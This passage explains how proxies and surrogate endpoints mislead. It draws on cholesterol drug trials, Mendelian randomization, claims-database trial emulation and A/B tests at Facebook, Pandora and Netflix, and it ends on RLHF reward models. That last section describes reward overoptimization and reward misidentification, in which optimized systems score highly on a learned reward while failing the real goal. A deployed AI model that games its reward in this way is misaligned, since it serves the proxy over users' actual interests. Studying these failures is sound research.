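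Several companies developed drugs that block CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol from HDL particles to LDL particles (the "bad" cholesterol). Three of these drugs went through large trials in people who had heart disease or were at high risk of it:

| Drug and trial | Patients | Change in HDL | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib (ILLUMINATE, 2007) | 15,067 | Up 72% | 25% more cardiovascular events, 58% more deaths |
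| Dalcetrapib (dal-OUTCOMES, 2012) | 15,871 | Up 31–40%, against 4–11% on placebo | Events in 8.3%, against 8.0% on placebo |
| Anacetrapib (REVEAL, 2017) | 30,449 | Up 104% | Major coronary events in 10.8%, against 11.8% on placebo |

Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure by about 5 mmHg in the large trial, and smaller trials had already shown a rise. As with flecainide, the company knew of a way the drug might cause harm but not how much it would matter. Dalcetrapib had little effect on blood pressure or LDL, so it comes closest to testing the effect of raising HDL alone, and it did not reduce cardiovascular events.

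Voight and colleagues cite similar results for two other treatments. Niacin raised HDL in patients already taking a statin but did not reduce cardiovascular events, and hormone replacement therapy raised HDL but did not prevent heart attacks.

### An experiment hidden in the records

Observational data sometimes contain unplanned randomness. A parent has two copies of most genes and passes on one at random. If one version of a gene raises HDL, some people inherit higher HDL by chance. *Mendelian randomization* uses such a gene as an instrument, like the app's randomly shown banner. Later illness can't change a person's genes, which rules out reverse causation.

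Genes can still fail the usual conditions for an instrument. Groups with different ancestry may differ in both genes and habits such as diet, so researchers usually adjust for ancestry. A gene may also affect the target by a route that bypasses the proxy. This problem, called *pleiotropy*, is the method's best-known weakness.

Voight and colleagues studied a variant of the gene LIPG that about 2.6% of people carry. It raises HDL by 0.14 mmol/L, or 0.29 standard deviations, and they found no effect on LDL, blood pressure, body weight or several other risk factors. In the cohorts, each additional standard deviation of HDL was associated with 0.62 times the odds of a heart attack. If that association were causal, carriers' odds should be 13% lower (0.62^0.29 ≈ 0.87).

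Among 116,320 people, 20,913 of whom had had a heart attack, carriers' odds of a heart attack were 0.99 times those of non-carriers (95% confidence interval 0.88 to 1.11). The predicted reduction would have put the odds ratio just below that interval.

The choice of gene matters a great deal, as we can see by using four of the variants they studied as if each were a valid instrument for HDL. The last column applies the Wald ratio on a logarithmic scale to their rounded figures, for an HDL increase of 0.39 mmol/L:

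| Gene | Change in HDL (mmol/L) | Change in other blood fats (mmol/L) | Change in heart attack odds | Implied effect of 0.39 mmol/L more HDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPL | +0.08 | Triglycerides −0.24 | −12% | −46% |
| CETP | +0.10 | LDL −0.03 | −4% | −15% |
| LIPG | +0.14 | None found | −1% | −3% |
| LIPC | +0.05 | Triglycerides +0.07 | +4% | +36% |

The cohorts implied a 30% reduction. An analyst who happened to choose LPL would have concluded that HDL is more protective than the cohorts suggested, although lower triglycerides may explain the benefit. All six HDL-raising variants that significantly reduced heart attacks also changed LDL or triglycerides.

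Voight and colleagues therefore built a second instrument from 14 common variants that they could link to HDL but not to LDL or triglycerides. An increase of one standard deviation in HDL from these variants multiplied the odds by 0.93, with an interval from 0.68 to 1.26. The interval excludes the benefit seen in cohorts but still allows a reduction of almost a third. They also acknowledge that they could not rule out every side effect of the LIPG variant.

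### Would genes have given the right answer in time?

The genetic study by Voight and colleagues came too late to predict torcetrapib's failure. Torcetrapib's large trial stopped in December 2006, before researchers had the genome-wide studies that supplied most of the variants Voight and colleagues used. Their study was published in May 2012, the same month that Roche abandoned dalcetrapib. Three earlier genetic studies had also found no benefit from higher HDL, but until then genetic studies of HDL had used smaller samples and few genes, often ones that affected several blood fats.

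Had the 2012 data existed ten years earlier, they would have correctly cast doubt on HDL as a target. They would have been less useful for judging the drugs, because genetic data can show the effect of a protein working less well, but not a drug's other effects. The CETP variant changes the same protein as the drugs do, and people who carry it have slightly fewer heart attacks. That is a fair forecast for anacetrapib but a bad one for torcetrapib, whose effect on blood pressure came from the particular molecule rather than from blocking CETP.

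### LDL, where the evidence agrees

For LDL cholesterol, the same methods gave consistent results. In the cohorts, the odds of a heart attack were 1.54 times as high for each standard deviation of extra LDL. When the extra LDL came from 13 variants that affected only LDL, the odds were 2.13 times as high. The genetic estimate may be larger because people carry the variants from birth, whereas a cohort study measures cholesterol in adulthood.

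Trial results also support this. The cardiologist Kausik Ray told Campbell (2026), in *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray*, that lowering LDL through five different pathways has reduced cardiovascular disease, with about 22% less risk for each 38 mg/dL reduction. Five unrelated drugs are unlikely all to help patients by some other route in proportion to the fall in LDL, though a single drug might. In November 2026, 2 Minute Medicine's *Inclisiran reduced major adverse cardiovascular events in topline phase 3 ORION-4 results* (2026) reported that another LDL-lowering drug had reduced these events more than placebo in people already taking standard treatment.

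Ray's rule also helps explain anacetrapib's trial result. Non-HDL cholesterol, which is mostly LDL, fell by 17 mg/dL. The rule predicts about 10% fewer events from this, and the trial found 9% fewer, which leaves little of the reduction to attribute to the doubling of HDL. Some cardiologists now want to use CETP inhibitors to lower LDL (Buzby, 2025, *CETP inhibition may fill treatment gaps for patients with uncontrolled LDL*).

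US regulators accept lower LDL as grounds for approving a drug. In July 2026 they approved enlicitide, a daily pill, before any trial had shown its effect on heart attacks. *Enlicitide LDL-C Lowering Holds Across Risk Levels Up to 2 Years* (Steinzor, 2026) reports that one of the two trials behind the approval found a 56% reduction in LDL after 24 weeks. The approval is reasonable given the record of similar drugs, but a new drug could still harm patients, as torcetrapib did when it lowered LDL by a quarter and increased deaths.

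### When genes and a trial disagree

Lipoprotein(a), or Lp(a), is another cholesterol-carrying particle, and genes largely determine how much of it a person has. Of the ten LDL-related variants that Voight and colleagues listed, the one associated with the largest increase in heart attacks (72%) also raises Lp(a). Genetic evidence like this persuaded many cardiologists that Lp(a) causes heart disease.

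Results from the first large trial of a drug aimed at Lp(a) were published in November 2026. According to the American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026), more than 8,300 adults with cardiovascular disease in 42 countries received either pelacarsen or a placebo. The drug lowered Lp(a) by 78%. After a median of 4.7 years, 12.3% of the pelacarsen group and 12.1% of the placebo group had suffered a major cardiovascular event, according to DocCheck's *Lipoprotein(a)* (2026). Even patients who started with especially high Lp(a) levels did not benefit.

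Ray still believes that Lp(a) causes heart disease. He suggests that treatment may need to start earlier or last longer, or may help only people whose other risk factors are uncontrolled. The patients in this trial already had heart disease, and their other risk factors were well treated. Genetic studies compare people who have had different Lp(a) levels all their lives, so the genetic and trial findings could both be correct. But a doctor deciding whether to prescribe pelacarsen needs to know what lowering Lp(a) now will do, and the genetic data did not predict that.

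### How often surrogates fail

CAST and torcetrapib are famous because they failed, so a list of such cases can't give a failure rate. The US accelerated approval programme is a less selective sample. It lets companies sell drugs for serious diseases based on a surrogate that regulators consider reasonably likely to predict a benefit, but the companies must then run trials to confirm the benefit.

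In JAMA in 2024, Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff reviewed 46 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017, leaving more than five years for confirmation. For 20 of them (43%), a confirmatory trial had shown that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life. Regulators had converted 29 to regular approval, withdrawn ten and left seven undecided. They could convert more uses than had shown these benefits because they often accept a second surrogate, such as a longer time before the tumour grows, as confirmation of the first.

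The other 57% includes drugs whose trials were unfinished or had not measured survival well, so it is not a failure rate either. These surrogates also differ from HDL in a cohort because researchers usually measured tumour shrinkage in patients who had taken the drug, so the main doubt was whether changing the proxy would change the target. Companies also seek approval only for drugs that already look promising. The 43% is therefore a poor guide to an arbitrary proxy found in a log, but surrogates good enough for a regulator often remain unconfirmed years later.

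### Repeating trials with insurance records

Insurance records contain prescriptions, hospital stays and often deaths, so analysts can sometimes skip the proxy and estimate a drug's effect on the target directly. To test how well this works, Wang, Schneeweiss and their colleagues tried to reproduce 32 drug trials using three US claims databases in a project called RCT-DUPLICATE (*Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, 2023).

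The researchers translated each trial's entry rules, treatments and outcomes into insurance codes. They used propensity scores based on more than 100 characteristics to match people who started one drug with similar people who started the other. They publicly registered each plan before comparing outcomes.

The adjustment often removed a lot of bias. In LEADER, a trial of a diabetes drug, patients on the drug had 0.87 times the placebo group's rate of cardiovascular events. The raw ratio in the databases was 0.57, which would suggest a far more effective drug, but matching raised it to 0.82.

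| Measure of agreement | All 32 trials | 16 closely copied | 16 less closely copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between trial and database effects | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Fully or partly agree on statistical significance | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| Database estimate inside the trial's 95% interval | 66% | 88% | 50% |
| Difference small enough to be chance | 75% | 88% | 69% |

Some trials were hard to copy because their patients did things that are rare in ordinary practice. IMPACT, a trial of inhalers for chronic lung disease, made participants stop their usual maintenance treatment when they were randomized, and stopping may itself cause flare-ups. The trial found 15% fewer flare-ups on the combined inhaler, while the databases showed 13% more. In such cases the estimate from the log may be correct but measure a different effect from the trial's, though hidden confounding could also contribute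 to the gap.

Trials with a placebo raised another problem, because insurers have no record of people taking one. The researchers instead used people starting another drug that should not affect the outcome. For three diabetes trials, that drug was much cheaper than the one being tested, so the groups probably differed in wealth, which claims data record badly. One of these trials, SAVOR-TIMI, found no effect on cardiovascular events, but the databases showed a 19% reduction.

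The 94% is probably too high for logs in general. Wang and Schneeweiss chose trials whose main variables the databases recorded, and they defined "closely copied" only after seeing what had gone wrong during the project. Knowing a trial's result could also influence how researchers design the copy. For two of the 32 trials, however, Wang and Schneeweiss registered their analysis and produced an estimate before the trial's results came out. Both estimates agreed with the trials on all three yes/no measures in the table.

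Copying a trial closely didn't guarantee the same result. ONTARGET, a trial of blood pressure drugs, was among the 16 closely copied trials. It found no difference between the treatments it compared, but the databases showed a 17% reduction. The project's negative controls and other control outcomes were also a poor guide to which estimates to trust. Five of the six unexpected control results came from emulations that agreed well with their trials, and four of the five emulations with results furthest from their trials had passed their control checks.

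## Online platforms: log-based estimates checked by A/B tests

The insurance-record project had 32 drug trials to check its results against. Large online platforms each run at least 10,000 *A/B tests* a year. These are randomized experiments that give different users different versions of a product. The platforms also keep detailed logs of the same users, so researchers can check log-based estimates against many experiments.

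Some of these checks test log-based estimates of the effect of an action that nobody randomized, such as showing an ad. Others test a surrogate index, which uses the log only to estimate the link from a short-term proxy to the target.

### Estimating an ad's effect from logs

Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, studied 663 comparisons from 563 advertising experiments on Facebook. In each experiment, Facebook withheld an ad from a random control group, typically a tenth of the eligible users. About 77% of the other users saw the ad, and the experiment measures how much it changed their behaviour. To imitate an advertiser without an experiment, the researchers then ignored the control group and compared the remaining users who saw the ad with those who didn't.

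People who see an ad spend more time on Facebook than people who don't, and tend to be more active elsewhere online. Facebook also shows ads more often to users it expects to respond. The researchers adjusted for more than 5,000 recorded features, including age, interests, past purchases and Facebook's own prediction of each user's response. One method was propensity score matching, as in the insurance study. The other was double machine learning, a version of the doubly robust estimator that uses flexible models for both the propensity and the outcome.

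The table shows the median *lift*, which is the percentage by which the ad raised an outcome among people who saw it:

| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching | Median error of double machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% | 115 points |
| Middle steps, such as filling a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% | 103 points |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% | 57 points |

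Both methods usually overestimated the ads' effects by a wide margin. The errors in the last column are larger than the gaps between the medians because some estimates were too high and others too low. For ads that truly raised final steps by about 60%, the median machine-learning estimate was 63%, but the middle half of the estimates ran from −1% to 182%. An advertiser therefore can't correct the estimates by dividing them by a standard factor.

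The adjustments helped. Double machine learning came closer than the raw comparison to the experimental result for about four outcomes in five, but it removed at least 80% of the raw comparison's error for only 20% of early steps, 42% of middle steps and 31% of final steps. Both methods were more accurate for ads aimed at new customers than for ads aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser, but their errors were still large.

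Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the models. Facebook holds an auction for each ad space, and platforms typically don't keep the information that determined who won, partly because storing it would be so expensive. They cite Tunuguntla, who built his own bidding system, kept detailed records of the bids and accurately recovered an experiment's result. Facebook's logs also can't fully explain why someone visited often enough to see the ad.

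The sample contains only large campaigns whose advertisers chose to experiment, so the figures may not apply to smaller ones.

### More ads and more subscribers

Log-based estimates can also get the direction of an effect wrong. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on almost 35 million listeners of Pandora, a music-streaming service. For 21 months from June 2014, Pandora randomly assigned listeners to different numbers of ads. Listeners in the group with the most ads heard 84% more per hour than those in the group with the fewest.

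Each extra ad per hour reduced listening in the final month by about 2%. It also led more people to pay for the ad-free version. Observational methods overestimated the loss of listening and wrongly indicated that more ads would reduce paid subscriptions. A manager who relied on them might have cut ads to gain subscribers and lost some instead.

Goli and colleagues got severely biased estimates from Pandora's records even when they treated differences in advertiser demand as a natural experiment and used them as instruments. Advertisers pay to reach particular age groups and cities, so some listeners hear more ads for reasons unrelated to their own choices. But people in different cities and age groups also have different listening habits. City dwellers, for instance, might hear more ads and listen less than people in the country, even if the ads weren't the reason.

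The experiment's length mattered too. After a month or two, the effect on listening was about a third of its eventual size, and it took 12 to 15 months to level off. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a later Pandora experiment on more than seven million users, in which the effect on listening again took over a year to level off, but the effect on subscriptions took less than six months. A six-month experiment would therefore have captured the full gain in subscriptions but only part of the loss of listening.

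### Estimating only the step from proxy to target

Netflix had better results when it asked less of its logs. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, used 200 A/B tests of personalization algorithms, with 1,098 test arms (versions under test). Their target was a metric averaged over the first 63 days. They predicted it with a surrogate index built from the same metric on each of the first 14 days:

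Index = b₀ + b₁ × (value on day 1) + … + b₁₄ × (value on day 14)

The researchers fitted the weights either to the same users' behaviour before the test began or to data from users in a similar test. Both sets of weights came from differences between users, not from the measured effects of past experiments, so confounding could distort them. They then compared the average index between randomized groups.

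The index and the full 63-day results led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. That is less impressive than it sounds, because about 79% of the arms had no significant effect at 63 days, so always answering "no significant effect" would have been right 79% of the time. The 95% also doesn't quite fit the other reported figures. The index found no significant effect in 86.5% of arms, and if that share and the 79% are exact, the two methods agreed at most 92.5% of the time.

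The results for launches are more informative. Suppose Netflix launches any version with a significant benefit. The paper gives figures of 79% and 65%, which its abstract calls recall. The main text instead calls the 79% precision, and the paper's later calculations fit that reading:

- **Precision, 79%.** Of the versions that the index would have launched, 79% also had a significant benefit at 63 days.
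- **Recall, 65%.** Of the versions with a significant benefit at 63 days, the index would have launched 65%.

Launch decisions based on the index would never have picked a version that was significantly worse at 63 days. They would have missed about a third of the good versions, which may be acceptable because the tests are shorter. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix would need to run about 53% more tests to make up for the missed launches, while two-week tests could free enough capacity to run up to four times as many.

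This is an easy case for a surrogate because the proxy is an early reading of the target, and the first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average. Two months is also short compared with the year or more that Pandora's listeners took to adjust. We can't infer from this result how well two weeks of viewing would predict whether people still subscribe two years later.

### Why confounding did less damage at Netflix

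Confounding affects the two kinds of estimate differently. Suppose each extra session a week truly raises the reminder app's renewal rate by 2 points, but the log-based estimate is 6 points because keen users have more sessions and renew more. If a randomized test shows that a redesign adds half a session a week, the predicted gain is 3 points, while the true gain is 1. The prediction is three times the true size but has the right sign. If the redesign adds no sessions, the prediction is correctly zero.

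With a single proxy, the exaggerated weight triples both the predicted effect and its margin of error, so it doesn't change whether the effect is statistically significant. Decisions based on significance can therefore stay the same despite a large amount of confounding.

The Facebook comparison has no such protection. An ad that does nothing will still seem to work if the people who saw it would have bought more than those who didn't anyway. This confounding adds a false effect to the true one, and when the true lift is 5%, even a modest difference between the groups can create a false effect much larger than the true one.

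The studies also score their estimates differently. Gordon and colleagues mainly measure how far each estimate is from the true lift, whereas the Netflix percentages measure how often two methods support the same decision. In the Facebook experiments, 1,160 of the 1,170 statistically significant effects were positive, so assuming that every ad works would have given the right direction in 99% of those cases without any log data. The difference in scoring doesn't fully explain the studies' different results, though, because the Netflix index was also about right in size on average, with occasional large errors.

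An index built from several proxies is less safe, because wrong weights can reverse the sign of the estimated effect. Suppose retention depends on reading time and not on clicks, but active users do more of both, so the weights estimated from the log are equal. A clickbait headline that raises clicks by 10 units and lowers reading time by 5 then scores +5, although its true effect on retention is −5.

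### When early gains turn into losses

Such reversals seem to be uncommon on platforms. *Evaluating for the long term* reports that 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities broadly agreed at a workshop that short-run and long-run effects usually have the same sign. Microsoft, for instance, could not find an experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction.

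The workshop's exceptions cluster in games, pricing, and content quality. Games can push players to spend more now and lose them later. Early results of pricing tests can mislead when some customers book further ahead than others, as on Airbnb. The best-known examples involve content quality.

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Facebook randomly gave some users a feed with fewer quality controls. The most important changes removed the penalties for clickbait and for pages that exist mainly to show ads. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users.

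YouTube saw the opposite pattern when it demoted videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. In both cases, a company deciding after three or four weeks would have chosen the wrong option for long-term activity.

Confounding of the action can't explain these reversals, because the platforms compared groups that did and didn't get the change. The reversals may happen because users take time to learn what a service is like. When Microsoft deliberately worsened Bing's search results, people put more effort into refining their queries but gradually came back less often. If the proxy had been the number of queries, the change could have looked like a success.

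Cunningham and colleagues point out that a log of what people saw is poor evidence of the conflict between quality and engagement. If a feed ranks items by a mix of the two, they can be negatively correlated among the displayed items even if they are unrelated among all items, an effect known as Berkson's paradox.

Reversals may also be more common than the workshop's experience suggests. Platforms run few long experiments, and teams usually stop tests that show very large early effects, so the long-run record leaves out many extreme changes. *Evaluating for the long term* says that systematic evidence is scarce. A company that keeps choosing whatever raises engagement most is likely to favour the kind of content where reversals occur. An internal Facebook analysis found that posts in the top 1–2% by reach were less likely than average to be rated "good for the world" by users.

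Two organizations that used log-based indices found that their launch decisions mostly agreed with the long-term results, even though the participants expected confounding to bias such indices. The organizations had few long experiments to check against, so a failure could have gone unnoticed. The estimates also tend to have narrow margins of error that leave out the uncertainty about confounding.

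Where possible, participants preferred proxies learned from past experiments.

### Learning a proxy from past experiments

This approach treats each past A/B test as one data point and checks whether the tests that raised the proxy also raised the target. If the true effects are small, the confounding in the logs still biases this comparison through sampling error, even though users were assigned at random.

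If we randomly divide the app's users into two groups and treat both the same, one group will by chance have slightly more of the keen users, and therefore more sessions and more renewals. If we repeat this fake experiment many times, the differences in sessions and renewals between the groups will be correlated, even though we changed nothing.

Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, show that measured effects combine the two sources:

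Covariance of measured effects = covariance of true effects + covariance of sampling errors

Suppose a company tests many headlines. Their true effects on clicks have a variance of 1, and each unit of extra clicks lowers retention by 0.5, so the covariance between the true effects on clicks and retention is −0.5. The sampling error in clicks has a variance of 3, and its covariance with the error in retention is 1.5, because active users click more and stay longer. A regression of measured retention effects on measured click effects then has a slope of (−0.5 + 1.5) / (1 + 3) = +0.25, so clickbait appears to raise retention when it actually lowers it.

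Adding more experiments of the same size only makes this wrong estimate more precise. Larger experiments help. With ten times as many users in each, the slope is (−0.5 + 0.15) / (1 + 0.3), or about −0.27, which at least has the right sign.

A simple remedy is to split each experiment's users at random, then measure the effect on clicks in one half and the effect on retention in the other. Because the two estimates come from different users, their sampling errors are no longer correlated. Bibaut and colleagues use a related method that leaves out one user at a time.

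Even without sampling error, a proxy may not work in the next experiment, because the proxies may not carry an action's whole effect on the target. The method still recovers the part they do carry, provided the rest is unrelated to the effects on the proxies. That condition fails if, for example, the designs that increase clicks most also irritate users most.

### Choosing a proxy for the decision at hand

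A proxy with the right true effects can still be useless if it is too noisy to measure. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, define a proxy's quality as the correlation between its *measured* effect and the *true* effect on the target:

Quality = r / √(1 + N)

Here r is the correlation between the true effects on proxy and target, and N is the variance of the proxy's sampling error divided by the variance of its true effects. The best proxy depends on the size of the experiment. For example, a well-aligned but noisy proxy (r = 0.9, N = 8) has a quality of 0.3, while a less aligned but more precise one (r = 0.5, N = 0.56) has a quality of 0.4. With 16 times as many users, N falls to a sixteenth for both, and the qualities rise to about 0.73 and 0.49, so the well-aligned proxy is now better.

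Tripuraneni and colleagues combined three metrics from 307 A/B tests of an industrial recommendation system, with weights that depended on each test's size. On held-out tests, the combination had a quality of 0.30, compared with 0.28 for an earlier method and 0.26 for the best single metric. Even the best proxy was only weakly correlated with the long-term effect.

Sometimes the target is available at the end of the test but too noisy to rely on. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) derives a weighted average of proxy and target for this case. A better proxy gets more weight, but the weight shifts to the target as the experiment grows.

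We can also judge a proxy by the decisions it would have led to. Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, estimate how much the target would have gained if a given rule had decided every past test. They choose the winning version using some of the users and measure its benefit on the rest, so that a version that won by luck doesn't get credit for that luck in the estimate.

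This method was applied to 123 past A/B tests at Netflix. A rule based on a new proxy learned from earlier experiments would have increased the total gain by an estimated 33% over the existing rule, and Netflix adopted the new rule. The evidence for an improvement was suggestive, with p-values between 0.07 and 0.09.

All these methods assume that future experiments resemble past ones. *Evaluating for the long term* warns that a proxy learned from tests of notifications may mislead in tests of ranking. One participant described how teams could make a proxy unreliable by targeting it. If activity on day 7 has predicted activity on day 60, a team can send everyone a notification every seven days. This raises day-7 activity, but the reason it predicted later activity no longer applies.

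### When sampling error helps

Correcting for correlated sampling error gives a better estimate of how true effects are related, but Provenzano (2026) argues in *The Noise Is the Signal* that it may not give a better ranking of proxies. In his example, proxy A has a true covariance with the target of 1.0 and proxy B has 0.8, so A is better. Sampling error adds 1.0 to A's covariance and 0.4 to B's. The gap between the proxies is 0.8 without correction (2.0 versus 1.2) and only 0.2 with exact correction.

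Both rankings would be right with unlimited experiments. With a limited number, the totals are uncertain, and subtracting the sampling-error term doesn't reduce that uncertainty. Detecting a gap a quarter as wide with the same reliability takes 16 times as many experiments.

The argument works only if better proxies also have more strongly correlated errors. Provenzano tested this on 262 experiments and 69 candidate proxies at the online retailer Zalando, using separate halves of each experiment's customers to measure how well the effects agreed. Ranking the proxies by correlated error gave a similar order to ranking them by agreement (rank correlation 0.65). In simulations based on this archive, using uncorrected data ordered 82% of proxy pairs correctly. Two methods that completely removed the shared error ordered 73% and 64% correctly. A mild correction, which adjusted only for noise in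 the proxy, did best at 85%.

On real experiments he had held back, the methods ranked much as the simulation predicted, but no method differed from the uncorrected data by a statistically significant amount.

The correlation between sampling errors largely reflects how the two metrics vary together across customers, which a company can also measure from an ordinary log. At Zalando, that correlation helped identify which proxies moved with the target in experiments. It could help a company choose which proxies to test, but Provenzano stresses that it doesn't show that changing the proxy will change the target.

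The guide would fail for clickbait, which raises clicks but lowers retention, even though users who click more also tend to stay. The balance also depends on how noisy the target is. At Zalando, only about 10% of the variation in measured effects on the target came from true effects, compared with at least 97% in the simulations that Bibaut and colleagues used to test their corrections. With a target as reliable as the one in those simulations, full correction becomes worthwhile with far fewer experiments.

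## Reward models trained on past preference comparisons

Netflix and Zalando could choose among proxies they already measured. Developers of language models usually have no ready measure of how good a response is, so they build one from a log of human choices. They show people two responses to the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and train a *reward model* to predict these choices. They then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

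### Fitting the score and optimizing it

A reward model takes a prompt x and a response y and produces a score, r(x, y). The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers y to y′:

Pr(y beats y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)])

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing

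Loss = −Σ log Pr(preferred response beats rejected response)

A pair adds 0.31 to the loss if the preferred response scores one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studies two common ways to optimize the score. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes n responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

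Optimizing a reward model's score helps users only if two causal claims hold. The features that raise the score must cause people to prefer a response, and the responses people prefer must be the ones that benefit them. A preference log contains evidence about what makes people prefer a response, but it doesn't record what happened to them afterwards. Suppose people ask whether two medicines are safe to take together, and they prefer answers in a confident tone. Even a randomized test of tone would show only that people prefer confident answers, not that those answers are correct. Gao and colleagues mention a similar case, in which a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it were grasping a ball.

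### Accurate reward models that produced bad behaviour

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested whether reward models learn the right features, using simulated robots. They generated the preferences from a known true reward, so approval and benefit were the same thing by design. After training reward models on 52,326 comparisons of recorded movements, they trained one set of robots on the learned reward and another on the true one:

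| Task | Reward model's accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In most of the feeding recordings, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so a spoon further towards the back of the head was usually closer to the mouth. The reward model learned to give higher scores when the spoon was further back instead of when it was closer to the mouth, and the robot then moved the spoon towards the person's head and even behind it. In all three tasks, the robots that failed got a higher learned reward than those trained on the true reward, so poor training of the robots doesn't explain the failures.

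Tien and colleagues call it *reward misidentification* when a learned reward predicts unseen preferences well but leads to bad behaviour when optimized. The unseen comparisons came from the same kind of recordings as the training data, so they contained few movements that would have exposed the mistake.

Gao and colleagues measured a similar failure in language models. To avoid the cost of human labels, they used a large reward model in place of people and had it label 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models on these labels and optimized responses against them. As optimization increased, the large model's score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, it followed the curve

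Large model's score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far optimization has moved the responses from those of the original language model, and α and β are constants that depend on the smaller reward model. The score peaks at d = α/(2β), and further optimization lowers it.

Gao and colleagues use answer length to illustrate causal Goodhart. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to reward length. Selecting for high scores would then produce longer answers that are no better. They expected this to affect their results much as random noise would, making the proxy's gains larger than the real ones. They attribute the eventual decline in true quality mostly to extremal Goodhart, in which length stops indicating quality beyond the range of the training answers. This explanation is an interpretation, since the experiments didn't measure the two effects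 separately.

### Responses as treatments, labels as outcomes

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, describe reward modelling in terms of a medical trial. The treatment is the prompt and the two responses, and the outcome is the label L(x; y, y′), which is 1 if a person would prefer y to y′ after prompt x, and 0 otherwise. Each person has a potential label for every possible pair of responses, but the log contains only the labels for pairs the person saw.

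Three assumptions are enough to identify the average label for any pair:

- **Consistency:** the recorded label is the person's potential label for the pair they saw.
- **Unconfoundedness:** the texts people see are independent of how they would judge any pair.
- **Overlap:** every combination of prompt and responses has some chance of appearing.

The share of people who preferred y in the log, p, is then also the share who would prefer it if everyone judged the pair. Inverting the Bradley-Terry formula gives

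r(x, y) − r(x, y′) = log[p / (1 − p)]

If 80% prefer y, its score is higher by log 4, or about 1.39 points. The logged comparisons can identify only such differences, because adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt would leave all the probabilities unchanged. These differences are enough to choose the best response to a given prompt.

Requiring overlap between whole texts is unrealistic because a new model's answers are hardly ever in the log, which is also why reweighting logged text failed. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore describe texts by a limited number of *latent features*, such as the prompt's topic and the response's accuracy, style and length. They assume these features capture everything about the texts that affects the reward. Under this assumption, overlap requires only that every combination of features can occur. The label for a new response can then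 be predicted from old responses with the same features.

Even this weaker condition may fail. Complete answers are seldom short, for instance, so a log may contain few answers that are both complete and short. The prompt's features matter too, because a summary should usually be more concise than a story. Nobody has a full list of the relevant features, so the reward model has to learn them from the data, and it may learn a feature that accompanies a cause instead of the cause itself.

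### Experts who judge answers to their own questions

Many companies collect preferences from people who write their own prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that this can introduce confounding. In their example, medical experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like such answers more than other people do.

Suppose half the users are experts, and every comparison pairs a technical response with a plain one. Whatever the question, 80% of experts and 20% of other users prefer the technical response. If experts write 90% of the questions about rare diseases, the technical response wins 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74% of those comparisons. It would win only 50% if the developer assigned the same questions to users at random.

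A developer who doesn't know which users are experts might conclude that questions about rare diseases call for technical answers. This does no harm as long as the same mix of people keeps asking those questions. The language model wrote both responses from the prompt alone, so among people who asked the same question, expertise didn't affect which responses they saw. The conclusion fails when the mix changes, for example when a hospital offers the chatbot to newly diagnosed patients.

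If the log recorded users' expertise, the developer could estimate the preferences of experts and other users separately. But if only experts had asked about rare diseases, the developer couldn't tell from the log whether everyone wants technical answers to such questions or only experts do.

Random sampling by the language model doesn't separate the features of a response either, because each sample determines length, tone and content together. If the model's informative answers are nearly always long, the log will contain little evidence about short informative answers.

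### Too few informative comparisons, or none

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar ran one experiment in which the data were only thin and another in which they lacked some combinations altogether.

For the first, they used UltraFeedback, a public dataset whose responses have scores from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and for following instructions. They defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and calculated the labels from it. The reward models saw the texts and labels but not the two scores. Each of four training sets had 15,000 comparisons, with a different correlation between a response's advantage in truthfulness and its advantage in instruction-following. The researchers then tested the models on new pairs with the same correlation, and on pairs in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better:

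| Correlation in training | Accuracy on familiar kinds of pairs | Accuracy when the two qualities conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

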